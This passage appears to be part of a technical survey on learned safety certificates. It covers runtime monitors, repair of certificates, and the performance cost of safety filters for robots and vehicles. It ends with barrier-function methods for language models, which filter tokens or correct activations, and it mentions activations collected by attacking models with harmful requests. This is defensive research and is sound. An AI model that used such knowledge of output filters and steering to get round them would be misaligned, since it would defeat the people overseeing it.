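| Predicted violations too | 1,000 | 99.09% | 100% | 91.67% |

At these rates, the drone would spend about seven seconds of a two-minute run in the unsafe set before the repair and about one second after the best repair. Monitoring the certificate helped more than monitoring collisions alone, even though it produced fewer training examples. This is probably because the certificate often fails while the drone can still avoid the collision, so the learner gets examples of states where a different action would help.

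The repaired function is still not a valid certificate, because its rate condition fails about 9% of the time. Yu and colleagues give no guarantee for the repaired policy either. It could be worse than the original, although they never saw this happen. They recommend the method only for policies that are already safe at least 90% of the time.

Their other test, a simulated ship among 32 others, needed a different repair. The ship's policy was already safe nearly all the time, but its certificate often failed its conditions. They therefore retrained only the certificate, first on violations from 15,000 runs and then on those from another 20,000. Violations became much rarer. A real ship cannot produce that many runs, so this method is better suited to testing between updates than to a machine in service.

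### Verifying the states just ahead

A monitor of visited states detects a violation only after the machine has reached it. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, instead verify the certificate for the states the machine could reach next. At every observation, their program computes a region containing all states the machine could reach within a short period, given the limits on its actions. A verifier then checks the certificate only in that region.

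Checking only the region ahead of the machine takes much less computation than checking the whole state space. With six state variables and 100 grid points per axis, the whole space has a trillion points, while a single path through it needs only about a hundred. The number of points in the region ahead is between the two and grows with the length of the look-ahead.

The look-ahead must also allow for the time the check takes. Suppose the program observes the machine every 0.1 seconds, and a fallback controller needs 2 seconds to bring it to safety. Each check then has to cover the next 2.2 seconds, because the first 0.1 seconds pass while the check runs, and its result has to remain valid for another 0.1 seconds until the next result arrives. Henzinger and colleagues prove that, with this look-ahead, if the program raises no alarm, the certificate's conditions hold along the machine's path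 for at least the next 2 seconds. The proof requires every check to finish within 0.1 seconds and the computed region to contain every state the machine can reach.

The cart example shows why such a monitor can raise unnecessary alarms. With a steering error of 1.2, the step condition fails only beyond 0.86, and the cart settles at 0.6. Suppose the monitor is given the cart's current position, 0.5, and a bound on its movement of at most 0.25 per step. A one-step check covers positions from 0.25 to 0.75, where the condition holds. A two-step check has to include positions up to 1.0, so the monitor raises an alarm about states that the cart would never reach under this policy.

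Henzinger and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated satellite approaching another in orbit, using barrier functions built from ReLU units. Their program checks whether the region ahead contains an unsafe state. If it does, the program searches between the satellite and that state for the edge of the certified set, then verifies the network's flat-sided linear pieces along that edge. This verification involves only linear inequalities.

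Full verification of one network, with eight hidden layers of 16 neurons each, had not finished after two hours. The runtime checks averaged less than 16 milliseconds per step for every network tested, well within the 0.1 seconds between control decisions. The monitor also showed that the certificate for the network with eight hidden layers was invalid, finding violations in 5 of 323 runs with a look-ahead of 4 seconds and in 164 with a look-ahead of 20 seconds. It raised no alarms for the two small networks that a full verifier had already proved correct.

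The reported times are averages, but the proof holds only if every check finishes in time. Henzinger and colleagues warn that checks may be slower near the edge of the certified set, where the program has more pieces to verify. This is also where a fallback controller has the least room to act. If a check takes too long, the program can run several checks in parallel and look further ahead to cover the delay.

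This monitor does not use a model of the policy, so engineers can retrain the policy without changing the monitor, provided the policy's actions stay within the assumed limits. The monitor does need a correct model of the satellite's dynamics. If a thruster sticks or an unmodelled force pushes the satellite, its real path may leave the computed region, and the lack of an alarm would no longer guarantee safety.

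### Betting against a certificate

A monitor can also test a certificate without a model, by comparing the certificate's predictions with what the machine does. This is harder when disturbances are random. A probabilistic barrier limits only the expected next value of B, so B may rise in a single step even if the certificate is valid. The monitor has to distinguish these chance increases from a steady upward drift.

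*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* does this with a betting game. The monitor keeps a number called the evidence, which starts at 1. Before each step it chooses a bet, and after the step it multiplies the evidence by

1 + (bet × rise in B).

With a bet of 10, a rise in B from 0.05 to 0.06 multiplies the evidence by 1.1, and a fall from 0.05 to 0.04 multiplies it by 0.9. The bet may never exceed 1 divided by the current value of B. Since B cannot fall below zero, this limit keeps the evidence from becoming negative.

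If the certificate is valid, B does not rise on average, so no betting strategy can make the evidence grow on average. Ville's inequality (Jean Ville, 1939) then limits the probability that the evidence ever reaches 1/α to at most α. For a false-alarm rate of at most α = 0.05 per run, the monitor raises an alarm when the evidence reaches 20. If every step multiplies the evidence by 1.1, the alarm comes at step 32, because 1.1³¹ is about 19.2 and 1.1³² is about 21.1. The limit on false alarms holds even though the monitor checks after every step, whereas an ordinary statistical test becomes less reliable each time someone looks at the results and decides whether to continue.

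The monitor's betting rule affects how quickly it detects an invalid certificate. The simplest rule always bets the maximum, 1/B. The evidence then equals B divided by its starting value, so this *direct monitoring* raises an alarm when B reaches 20 times that value. If a run starts at B = 0.1, B would have to reach 2. But an unsafe state may have a value of only 1, so the machine could have an accident without triggering the alarm.

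The paper's *adaptive betting* rule bets more when B has recently been rising and nothing when it has been falling. Suppose B falls from 0.2 to 0.02 and then climbs to 0.4. Under direct monitoring, the evidence ends at 2, because the fall cancels most of the later climb. A monitor that stopped betting during the fall and bet the maximum during the climb would reach 20. The actual rule takes a few steps to respond when B changes direction, so it gains somewhat less. The rule also gives older changes in B less and less weight, because an early fall would otherwise hide a later climb.

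The experimenters compared the two rules on two simulated oscillators with invalid certificates. One certificate was valid until they added a random push to the system at step 100. The other was learned from samples and was invalid from the start. They ran each system 1,000 times from each of 1,000 starting states. Under a valid certificate, at most 5% of the runs from a starting state would raise an alarm, so they counted a state as flagged if more than 5% did. With the constant threshold of 20, adaptive betting flagged 82.1% and 79.0% of the starting states, while direct monitoring flagged 18.1% and 24.0%. Neither rule flagged any starting state under two valid certificates.

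Direct monitoring still did better in some cases. On the pushed oscillator, it raised an alarm in every run from some starting states with very low values of B, while adaptive betting raised one in at most 92% of runs from any one starting state. Both rules have the same limit on false alarms, so the advantage of adaptive betting has been shown only in experiments and may not hold for every system.

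An alarm is evidence against the certificate, but the system may still be safe. In a further test with a more cautious threshold, 47% of the runs on the pushed oscillator raised an alarm, but none became unsafe. On the other oscillator, 43% of runs became unsafe. Stopping each run at its alarm prevented only about half of these, reducing the share to 23%.

### A test on a robot arm

The experimenters also attached the monitor to a simulated robot arm controlled by a large pretrained policy that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. The arm had to open a drawer, put a bowl on a plate and put a wine bottle on a rack. The experimenters introduced six faults, such as rotating the arm's commands by 90 degrees or pushing its hand with a constant force. A run counted as unsafe if the hand left a box around the workspace. When the monitor raised an alarm, the robot set its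 motion command to zero and locked its brakes.

The three thresholds tested all use α = 0.1. The constant threshold is 10. The early-warning threshold starts at about 3.7 and rises to 10 during the run, while the patient threshold starts at about 550 and falls to 10. The table covers the 180 faulty runs.

| Threshold | Runs with an alarm | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protective stop | – | 46.11% | 6.67% |
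| Early warning | 76.11% | 10.56% | 5.56% |
| Constant | 72.78% | 22.22% | 5.56% |
| Patient | 35.00% | 36.11% | 6.67% |

The early-warning threshold prevented the most unsafe runs, but its theoretical limit on false alarms is about 27% per run instead of 10%. None of the 30 fault-free runs raised an alarm, but 30 runs are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of several percent.

Computing the barrier value and updating the evidence took an average of 0.43 milliseconds per step, while the robot made a decision every 50 milliseconds. The barrier function uses 134 quantities, including the positions of the objects, which the simulator supplied directly. A physical robot would have to measure or estimate them, which would take more time.

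Most of the failures the monitor missed were fast. In several, the arm left the box within 35 to 39 steps, or about two seconds, before the monitor had gathered enough evidence to raise an alarm. Slower failures can also go undetected if the run is short. On the oscillator whose certificate was wrong from the start, the monitor needed about 300 steps to gather enough evidence, and runs of 100 steps raised no alarms. A run without an alarm therefore doesn't prove that the certificate is valid, because the run may have been too short or may not have visited the states where the certificate fails.

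A machine that runs many times also needs a higher threshold. The monitor resets its evidence to 1 at the start of each run, so a 5% limit per run allows about five false alarms in 100 runs. To keep the chance of any false alarm across all 100 runs below 5%, engineers can divide α by 100, which raises the threshold from 20 to 2,000. If the evidence grows by a factor of 1.1 at each step, the alarm comes at step 80 instead of step 32.

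### Learning a new safe set during flight

After an alarm, the machine needs a certificate that fits the new conditions. In the method of Fisac and colleagues, a quadrotor learns a new safe set while it flies. *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Herbert, Choi and colleagues, 2021) speeds up this method and tests the faster version in simulation.

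As before, a Gaussian process estimates the disturbance at every state from measurements taken during the flight. The program takes the range within three standard deviations of the estimate, which contains 99.7% of the predicted values at that state. If the estimate near the floor is an upward push of 2 m/s² with a standard deviation of 0.3, the range there is 1.1 to 2.9 m/s². Higher up, where there is less wind, the range may be centred on zero.

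Reachability analysis turns these ranges into a safe set. The program first gives each state a value equal to its present clearance from the floor and ceiling. It then lowers this value wherever the worst disturbance in the range could bring the quadrotor closer to a crash, even with the best thrust. It repeats this over the whole grid until the values stop changing. The final values give the new safe set and safety controller.

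A *warm start* begins this calculation from the old safe set's values instead of the present clearances. If the disturbance has hardly changed, the old values are almost right, so the program needs only a few rounds. Herbert and colleagues rely on earlier proofs that the result is either exact or too cautious.

For a quadrotor that moves only up and down, the warm start reduced the average computation time from 2.60 to 0.13 seconds when the disturbance had not shifted, and from 2.43 to 0.71 seconds after a simulated fan came on. The faster computation made little difference to the total wait, because the program spent most of that time collecting data and fitting the Gaussian process. The new data showed that the wind was pushing the quadrotor away from the floor, so the new safe set allowed it to fly low again.

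A more realistic quadrotor model has ten state variables, and a single grid would need about 10¹⁷ points. Herbert and colleagues split the model into three parts, one for each axis of motion, which reduced the total to about 12 million points. An update then took 3.1 hours. The warm start shortened this to 22 minutes, and solving the problem on a coarse grid before refining it reduced the time to 2 minutes. In a full simulation with the other flight programs running, updates took 206.6 seconds on average. The split is exact only while the quadrotor stays nearly level, because steep tilting would make the three motions affect one another.

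The new guarantee also depends on the learned ranges. A 99.7% range at each state does not give a 99.7% guarantee for all states at once, and the Gaussian process may be wrong about places the quadrotor has not visited. In real flights by Fisac and colleagues, for example, a safe set based on only 10 seconds of data was too large.

### Safe sets computed in advance

A drone that can hover safely may be able to wait three minutes for a new safe set, but a car in traffic can't. If engineers know which changes to expect, they can do the computation before deployment. The cart, for example, could carry both its original certificate, which covers steering errors of up to 1.05 in either direction, and the repaired one, which covers errors of up to 1.5. When the measured error exceeds 1.05, the cart can switch to the repaired certificate at once, because that certificate's safe set contains all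 of the original set and so already includes the cart's current state.

In *Parameter-Conditioned Reachable Sets for Updating Safety Assurances Online*, Borquez, Nakamura and Bansal (2022) extend this idea from a short list to a continuous range. They treat the quantity that may change, such as wind strength, as an extra state variable that stays constant during the calculation, so one computation covers every value in the range. On a grid, each extra variable multiplies the computation required, so they instead train a neural network using DeepReach. This method samples random states and parameter values and penalises the network wherever its output does not satisfy the reachability equation. During operation, the machine gives the network the current parameter value and gets the corresponding safe set.

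In one simulation, a vehicle tried to escape a pursuer when an engine failure halved its maximum turning rate. With the updated safe set, it began to evade immediately and narrowly escaped. With the old one, it continued towards its goal, began to evade too late and collided. However, the failure had already put the vehicle in a state from which the pursuer could force a collision, so updating the safe set could not restore the guarantee. The vehicle escaped only because its engine recovered in time.

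Borquez and colleagues acknowledge that the learned safe sets have no formal guarantee. The network satisfies the reachability equation only approximately and, like a learned barrier function, may be wrong between its training samples. It can therefore label an unsafe state as safe. A proof would have to cover every combination of state and parameter value, which is harder than verifying a single safe set. The method also cannot handle changes that were not included as parameters.

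*Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (Nakamura and Bansal, 2022) applies the same method to human drivers. A simulated car uses a neural network to predict what another driver will do, and tracks how well the predictions match the driver's actions. When the match is poor, the car widens the range of actions it treats as possible and looks up a larger set of positions to avoid. Each lookup took 0.0037 seconds on average.

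In one test, a human driver unexpectedly made a U-turn from the far lane as the car approached at 21 m/s. With the adjustment, the car detected the danger 52 metres before the stop line and stopped in time. Without it, the car detected the danger only 10 metres before the line and crashed, because it needed 22 metres to stop even at its maximum braking of 10 m/s².

These predictions are less certain than the term "reachable set" suggests. For each of the other driver's controls, the set covers only the middle 7.5% of the predicted distribution, which the car widens when its confidence falls. Nakamura and Bansal also tuned the lowest confidence level by hand to make the car safe in the two scenarios they report. The result is a faster warning system, but it doesn't prove that the other driver will stay inside the set. The lookup works only for the range of actions used in training.

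Some parameters, such as the friction of an icy road, are hard to measure directly. In *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) keep a probability distribution over the possible values of the friction and update it as the car drives. At each step, the program estimates the probability that the car will stay in its lane over a fixed future period. It permits only actions that keep this probability from falling too quickly towards the required minimum. For example, if the minimum is 90%, the current estimate is 98%, and the estimate may fall by at most half of the difference in one step, the chosen action must keep the expected next estimate at 94% or more.

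The guarantee applies only to the average, not to each drive. An average of 90% could mean that nine drives in ten are perfectly safe and the tenth is certain to fail. The theorem also requires the car to start above the minimum and to have a permitted action at every step. If the car reaches ice and its estimate drops to 70%, the rule permits only actions that raise the expected estimate to 80% in one step, and there may be none.

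### Staying safe until the new certificate is ready

Half of the local repairs by Lv and colleagues took less than 30 seconds, but even local repairs would leave a moving machine without a proof until they finished. A common solution is the *Simplex architecture*, in which a monitor transfers control from a complex controller to a simple, verified fallback controller. The fallback controller's own proof must hold under the new conditions, and the machine must still be inside that controller's safe set when the transfer happens.

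If a policy update introduced the steering error of 2.5, the original cart policy, u = −2x, is a good fallback. The dynamics have not changed, so the old proof still applies, and the monitor detects the problem when the cart is at 0.65, inside the old certified set. But a crosswind that pushes the cart 0.25 to the right at each step produces the same motion under the original policy, so switching to that policy changes nothing and the cart still heads for 1.25. A more forceful controller, u = −4x, would keep the cart safe in this wind. The cart's next position would be 0.6x + 0.25, so it would settle at 0.625 without leaving the safe range. The engineers would need to have prepared this controller, and proved that it works in such wind, before the wind arrived.

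A fallback controller therefore protects against a bad policy update more reliably than against changed dynamics, which may also invalidate the fallback's own proof. While the quadrotor of Herbert and colleagues waits for a new safe set, it retreats to a smaller part of the old one, where the measured disturbances still fit the old assumptions, and keeps using the old safety controller. The same kind of retreat kept the real quadrotor off the ground in the fan experiment. Retreating works only if such a part exists and the vehicle can still reach it, and the smaller area restricts what the vehicle can do.

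The robot arm's protective stop requires fewer assumptions. It needs working brakes and enough warning, but it does not depend on the learned policy or on the accuracy of its commands. In the faulty runs where an alarm came before the arm would have left the box, the median warning was 52 steps, or 2.6 seconds. That is ample time to lock a brake but too little for a machine that needs 5 seconds to slow down. Engineers who use the look-ahead method of Henzinger and colleagues can choose the warning time to match the fallback controller, though this takes more computation and causes more unnecessary alarms.

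Returning control to the learned policy requires new evidence that it is safe. On the robot arm, the experimenters used three more runs to estimate how each fault had changed the arm's response to commands, then corrected the policy's commands to compensate. This resembles the method of Nadali and colleagues but comes without a proof. The share of unsafe runs fell to 0.56%, and the arm completed 56% of its tasks instead of 7%. The monitor still raised an alarm in 18% of runs, and the barrier function it used had never passed a formal check, so the arm would still need its monitor and brakes.

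## What does caution cost in performance?

Most of the protections described so far also forbid harmless things. The cart's certificate covers steering errors of up to 1.05, although the cart stays safe up to 2. A certified box of weights leaves out many safe networks, and the policies that Lv and colleagues repaired earned 16.2% less reward than the original. Part of such a loss comes from safety itself, since a car that stops for pedestrians arrives later. The rest comes from unnecessary caution, which a better certificate or model could remove.

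### Three measures of conservatism

One measure is the size of the certified set divided by the size of the truly safe set, which contains every state from which some policy could keep the system safe forever. The cart's original certificate covers positions up to 0.707 out of 1, or 71%. With more state variables, the same coverage of each variable gives a much smaller ratio. Covering 71% of the range of each of six variables certifies only an eighth of the total volume.

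Engineers can also count how often the filter overrides the policy. This is easy to record, but a low count may only mean the policy has adapted to a strict filter. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), robots train with the same filter they use in service, and so learn to avoid unnecessary overrides.

The third measure is lost reward, which depends on the policy used for comparison. An unrestricted policy may earn more because it takes risks. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* instead compares filtered policies with the best policy that never causes an accident. It defines a perfect filter as one that changes an action only if the action could take the system out of the truly safe set. With such a filter, an optimal policy earns as much in the long run as the best accident-free policy. Any shortfall therefore comes from an imperfect filter or incomplete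 training.

The paper's simulations also show that a filter can help a policy learn. A small car had to circle quickly inside a square wall. One filter simulated each proposed action followed by an attempt to stop, and allowed the action only if the car would stop safely. The car never hit the wall during training, and it ended with a higher reward than a car trained without a filter, probably because it spent less time on actions that led to crashes. But this filter could use stopping as a fallback because a stopped car stays safe, and many machines have no such fallback.

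### How uncertainty uses up space

A variant of the cart shows why caution reduces performance. Its next position is x + 0.1u + d, where x is its current position, the steering u lies between −2 and 2, and d is an unknown push of at most D in either direction. Positions with |x| > 1 are unsafe. The filter controls only x + 0.1u, the position the cart would reach without the push. Since the push can move the cart up to D farther out, the filter must keep this position within 1 − D of the middle.

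| Largest push D | Farthest permitted target | Permitted steering at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −2 to 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | −2 to −0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | −2 to −1 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | −2 only |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | none |

Steering can move the cart at most 0.2 per step. If the largest push, D, is 0.2 or less, the cart can cancel it even at the edge, so every position up to 1 is safe. If D is larger, no safe set exists. With D = 0.25, a steady push of that size moves the cart outward by at least 0.05 per step however it steers, so the cart becomes unsafe within 21 steps even if it starts in the middle.

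The three measures can give different results for this cart. Suppose the real pushes never exceed 0.02 and average zero, but the engineer assumes D = 0.15. The certified set still covers every safe position, so the first measure shows no conservatism. But if the cart's reward equals its position, this assumption lowers its average reward from 0.98 to 0.85, a loss of 13%. A policy that aims for 0.9 would trigger an override at nearly every step once it got there. Retraining it to aim for 0.85 would eliminate the overrides but leave the reward just as low.

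### When no action passes the filter

A filter that uses a learned model must judge each action by its worst possible effect given the model's uncertainty. If that uncertainty is large, every action may fail the filter's condition, even when a safe one exists. A common workaround is to let the filter violate the condition at a penalty, so that it picks the action with the smallest violation. At x = 1 with D = 0.25, that action is u = −2, which misses the permitted target by 0.05. The machine keeps moving, but Kushwaha and Biron (2026) warn in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* that the workaround makes safety a matter of degree and can hide errors in the model.

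Capone, Cosner and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Online Dynamics Learning with Initially Unknown Models and Infeasible Safety Certificates*, use the time before the machine reaches the edge of the safe set to collect data. Their barrier function is positive on the safe set, so a safe action must not let it fall too fast. Suppose it may fall by at most 0.5 per second, and the model makes these predictions:

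- under action A, the barrier value stays level, give or take 1 per second;
- under action B, it falls by 0.2 per second, give or take 2.

In the worst case, the value falls by 1 under A and by 2.2 under B, so the filter rejects both. The method then picks B because it has the best possible outcome, a rise of 1.8. Trying B narrows the range of its possible effects. If B turns out to raise the value by 0.6, give or take 0.1, it passes the filter. If it lowers the value by 1.5, the method rules it out and tries A.

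The machine must collect enough data before it reaches the edge of the safe set. If the barrier value is 2 and can fall by at most 10 per second, the machine is at least 0.2 seconds from the edge, and collecting 1,000 measurements in that time requires 5,000 per second. Capone and colleagues prove that with enough measurements, some action will, with high probability, pass the filter before the machine reaches the edge. The proof assumes a valid barrier function, a true system in which some action always satisfies the barrier condition with a margin, and known limits on how fast the state changes and how irregular the dynamics are. It doesn't require an initial model or a fallback controller.

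In simulation, a car with cruise control had a usable filter again after about 6 seconds, and a quadrotor after about 2 seconds. Both stayed safe, but they took up to 100,000 measurements per second, which few real robots could match. In further tests with less frequent measurements, the method sometimes failed, though less often than random actions.

### Growing the safe set

Capone and colleagues' method stops exploring as soon as one action passes the filter, so the machine may stay far from the true limit of safety. More generally, a small safe set keeps the machine from collecting data in unfamiliar states, so the model stays uncertain about them, which keeps the safe set small. Kushwaha and Biron list this restriction on exploration as an open problem for barrier methods and consider ways of enlarging the safe set underdeveloped.

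*Safe expansion* extends a certificate to states the system has not visited by assuming that the dynamics change gradually from one state to the next. Suppose the cart is certified only up to 0.5, where engineers have established that pushes never exceed 0.05. Suppose also that the largest push grows by at most 0.5 per unit of distance. At 0.8, the largest push is then at most 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.2, which the cart can just cancel, so the certificate can extend to 0.8 before the cart has gone there. If measurements at 0.8 again establish a limit of 0.05, the next extension reaches 1, but if the limit there is really 0.2, the expansion stops at 0.8.

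An early example is Wang, Theodorou and Egerstedt (2017), in *Safe Learning of Quadrotor Dynamics Using Barrier Certificates*. Their simulated quadrotor weighed 1.4 times as much as its model assumed and flew in an unknown wind that accelerated it at a tenth of gravity. It started with a cautious barrier function and then repeated three steps:

1. It flew to the state in the certified set where its Gaussian process was most uncertain, with a filter keeping it inside the set.
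2. It measured its motion there and updated the model.
3. It enlarged the set as far as the barrier condition allowed under the new uncertainty.

The barrier function included a term equal to μ times the square of the vertical speed, so a smaller μ permitted faster flight. Over the whole process, μ fell from 6.3 to 0.6, which raised the highest permitted vertical speed, 1/√μ, from about 0.4 to 1.3 metres per second. The quadrotor never left its certified set, and the limits on its position stayed the same.

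The guarantee is weaker than the paper states, because its confidence ranges, like those of Herbert and colleagues, hold for only one state at a time. The method also assumes that a controller can fly the quadrotor to any chosen state in the set. If the payload changes later, the old measurements no longer describe the quadrotor, so the set may have to shrink and grow again.

### Fixed and adaptive constraints

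When conditions keep changing, a fixed safety limit strict enough for the worst of them is too strict for the rest. Adaptive constraints tighten only when conditions require it. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) tested this idea on a simulated car merging onto a highway while traffic density, other drivers' aggressiveness and sensor noise changed.

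The method, LILAC+, forecasts these conditions and adjusts the required gaps and closing speeds accordingly. It makes these limits stricter if conditions seem likely to change faster than the car can adapt. It also spreads a budget of permitted safety costs over the remaining steps. With 10 units left for 100 steps, each step may use 0.1, or less if the method forecasts risky conditions. The table shows averages over 30 runs. Violations are time steps on which the car broke a safety rule.

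| Constraints | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 165.10 | 177.56 |
| Fixed | 4.76 | 119.48 |
| Adaptive (LILAC+) | 1.55 | 109.70 |

Fixed constraints removed 97% of the violations and reduced reward by a third. The adaptive constraints in LILAC+ removed two thirds of the remaining violations and reduced reward by another 8%. Reward fell by about 0.36 units for each violation that the fixed constraints prevented and by about 3 units, roughly eight times as much, for each further violation that LILAC+ prevented.

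On average, the adaptive car kept less clearance than the fixed one but broke fewer rules, which suggests it kept its distance where that mattered most. But the experiment did not test stricter fixed constraints, which might have made the car as safe with a similar loss of performance. LILAC+ also got the traffic conditions directly from the simulator, whereas a real car would have to estimate them.

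*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) studied changes the robot could not observe directly. In each run, the simulator altered gravity, mass, friction and other properties. A prediction model estimated the new dynamics from recent motion, without retraining. When the robot came near a hazard, the shield sampled several actions from the policy and kept those whose predicted distance from danger exceeded an allowance for prediction error. If none qualified, the shield chose the sampled action with the best safety score.

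The table compares a standard algorithm, RCPO, with a version that adds the shield and a training term that discourages risky actions. The shield sampled 50 actions at a time. The violation rate is the percentage of time steps near the end of training that had a violation.

| Robot and task | Reward: RCPO | Reward: shielded | Violation rate: RCPO | Violation rate: shielded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
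| Point, goal | 16.35 | 14.37 | 2.50% | 2.34% |
| Point, button | 8.97 | 7.34 | 1.69% | 1.58% |
| Point, push | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.63% | 0.53% |
| Point, circle | 30.78 | 28.24 | 2.47% | 1.87% |
| Car, goal | 15.64 | 13.23 | 2.23% | 2.65% |
| Car, button | 5.74 | 4.88 | 1.89% | 1.52% |
| Car, push | −0.09 | 0.00 | 0.60% | 0.50% |
| Car, circle | 11.83 | 11.08 | 1.58% | 1.49% |

The violation rate fell in seven of the eight cases, usually slightly, and reward fell by 6% to 18% on every task except pushing, which neither version learned well. With 10 sampled actions instead of 50, violations fell in only four cases. Each result comes from three training runs, so many of these differences could be noise. Kwon and colleagues conclude that their method balances reward and safety better than the alternatives, but these figures support that conclusion only modestly.

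The shield was active on 7% to 29% of time steps, depending on the task. These figures are upper limits on how often it changed the policy's action, because the policy might have picked the same action anyway. For the first 100 steps of each run, the shield collects data to calibrate its allowance for prediction error and does not yet apply that allowance. A robot whose dynamics have just changed therefore has the least protection at the start, when its model is also least reliable.

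### Worst-case and probabilistic bounds

How much performance a system loses to caution depends largely on whether its certificate must cover every possible disturbance or only most of them. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* argues for covering them all when a single failure would be catastrophic. A limit on average violations can still permit a rare disaster, while with a worst-case guarantee engineers know exactly under which conditions the machine is safe. On the benchmarks that Kushwaha and Biron could compare, hard filters usually had almost no violations once deployed, whereas methods that only penalise violations in the reward had violation rates of 1% to 10%.

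Advocates of worst-case bounds concede that their perfect filter is an ideal. Computing one on a grid becomes impractical beyond about six state variables. When experimenters replaced the perfect filter with a learned approximation that checked only the current state's estimated safety, their car had some accidents during training, but fewer than without a filter.

The case for probabilistic bounds is that the worst case may be too rare to plan around. Suppose that pushes on the cart stay within 0.1 on 999 steps out of 1,000 but can reach 0.25 on the other. A worst-case analysis has to assume a push of 0.25 at every step, so it finds no safe set at all. A probabilistic analysis can still compare policies:

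- If the cart aims for 0.9, one large push can make it unsafe. Over 1,000 steps, the risk could be as high as 63%.
- If it aims for 0.75, one large push takes it no farther than 1, and it can start to return on the next step. An accident requires two large pushes in a row, so over 1,000 steps the risk is at most about 0.1%.

The second figure assumes that large pushes occur independently. Real gusts tend to cluster, which could make the true risk much higher. Kushwaha and Biron argue more generally that a probabilistic guarantee is only as good as the calibration of its uncertainty model.

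The bound that Kwon and colleagues prove also allows violations even when the shield always finds a safe action. It limits the long-run violation rate to δ + ε(1 − δ), where δ is the error rate of the predictions and ε is how often the shield finds no safe action. They set δ to 2%, which allows 20 violations in 1,000 steps when ε = 0. If the shield finds no safe action on 5% of steps, the limit rises to 6.9%. They acknowledge that guaranteeing ε = 0 would require complete knowledge of the dynamics, and warn that such bounds can create false confidence outside the conditions they assume. They recommend using the shield as one of several layers of protection.

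Retraining the policy can invalidate a calibrated error bound, but a worst-case filter needs no new proof as long as disturbances stay within the assumed range. A team that updates its policy often may therefore be more willing to accept the reward it loses by using the filter.

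## Can a language model have a safe-set certificate?

Researchers have applied barrier functions to language models, but nobody has proved that a deployed model never writes harmful text. The existing guarantees concern a classifier's score or an idealised version of the network.

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then picks a token and adds it to the text. In control terms, each new token is a time step. The state can be the text so far or the model's *activations*, the lists of numbers that each layer of the network computes for each token. A learned function marks which states are safe. In the methods below, its value is at least zero for states it marks as safe and negative for those it marks as unsafe.

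### Filtering the next token

The closest counterpart to a robot's action filter is the method that Miyaoka and Inoue (2024), in *CBF-LLM*, introduced. The state is the text x, the action is the next token, and h(x) is the score of a separate text classifier. The filter admits a token only if

h(x with the token added) ≥ γ·h(x),

where γ is a constant between 0 and 1. This is the step condition with the sign reversed and γ in place of λ. If the current score is 0.5 and γ is 0.4, the next score must be at least 0.2. The filter sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the rest. By the usual induction, a text that starts with a score of at least zero never falls below it.

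The dynamics are exact here, because adding a token always produces the expected text. The proof requires an admissible token at every step, but Miyaoka and Inoue do not show that one always exists. The proof also does not establish that the classifier is right.

A later version, *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models* (Miyaoka and Inoue, 2025), used the filter to make Meta's Llama 3 write positive text. The classifier was RoBERTa, a much smaller language model trained to recognise sentiment. Llama 3 continued 50 openings from Reddit by up to 30 tokens each, and another language model rated the results from 0 to 1.

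| Filter | Positivity | Naturalness | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| γ = 0 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| γ = 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| γ = 1 | 0.66 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

The filter keeps RoBERTa's score from turning negative, but the independent rating rose only modestly for γ below 1. With γ = 1, the filter doesn't allow the score to fall at all, and it rejected about 350 candidates for each token added to the text. One text generated with this setting ended in a string of cheerful hashtags that passed the filter but made little sense.

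The filter can also be too cautious, because RoBERTa was trained on complete texts but has to classify unfinished ones. The filter may block a sentence that begins with a criticism and ends with a compliment. Looking several tokens ahead reduces this problem but takes more computation.

### A polytope of safe activations

Running a separate classifier on every candidate token is slow, so other methods use the model's own activations. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) describes the safe region as a *polytope*, a region bounded by flat faces. Each face is a linear constraint on features calculated from the activation, and a safe activation must satisfy every constraint.

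Suppose two features, p and q, must satisfy p ≤ 1, q ≤ 1 and p + q ≤ 1.5. The point (0.9, 0.9) satisfies the first two constraints but violates the third, because its sum is 1.8. The method, SaP, would look for the smallest change that satisfies all three, such as moving the point to (0.6, 0.9). The model then continues from the corrected activation.

SaP learns the polytope's faces from examples labelled safe or unsafe. Training penalises safe examples that violate any constraint and unsafe examples that violate none. The learned polytopes correctly classified 84% to 91% of test examples from three language models. By contrast, a verifier would reject a robot's barrier function if it misclassified a single unsafe state.

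### How BarrierSteer works

*Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) replaces the flat faces with curved ones and uses a formula to calculate the correction instead of searching for it. The method, BarrierSteer, has three stages.

1. *Collecting activations.* Tran and colleagues used nine known attacks to try to make each model comply with 320 harmful requests. A classifier labelled each response safe or unsafe, and every token's activation at layer 20 received the label of the whole response. This produced about 2.75 million labelled activations per model.
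2. *Fitting the barriers.* They trained four neural networks, b₁ to b₄, on these activations. On a safe activation all four should be at least zero, and on an unsafe one at least one should be clearly negative.
3. *Correcting the activation.* At each new token, the program evaluates the barriers. If any is negative, it combines them into one function B, which approximates the lowest of the four, and calculates a correction.

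The training loss contains no step condition, so the barriers are trained as ordinary classifiers. The correction is supposed to enforce the step condition during generation. The program treats the change from the previous token's activation to the present one as a movement u, and replaces it with the nearest movement that satisfies

∇B·u + αB ≥ 0,

where ∇B is the direction in which B rises fastest, and α sets the strength of the correction.

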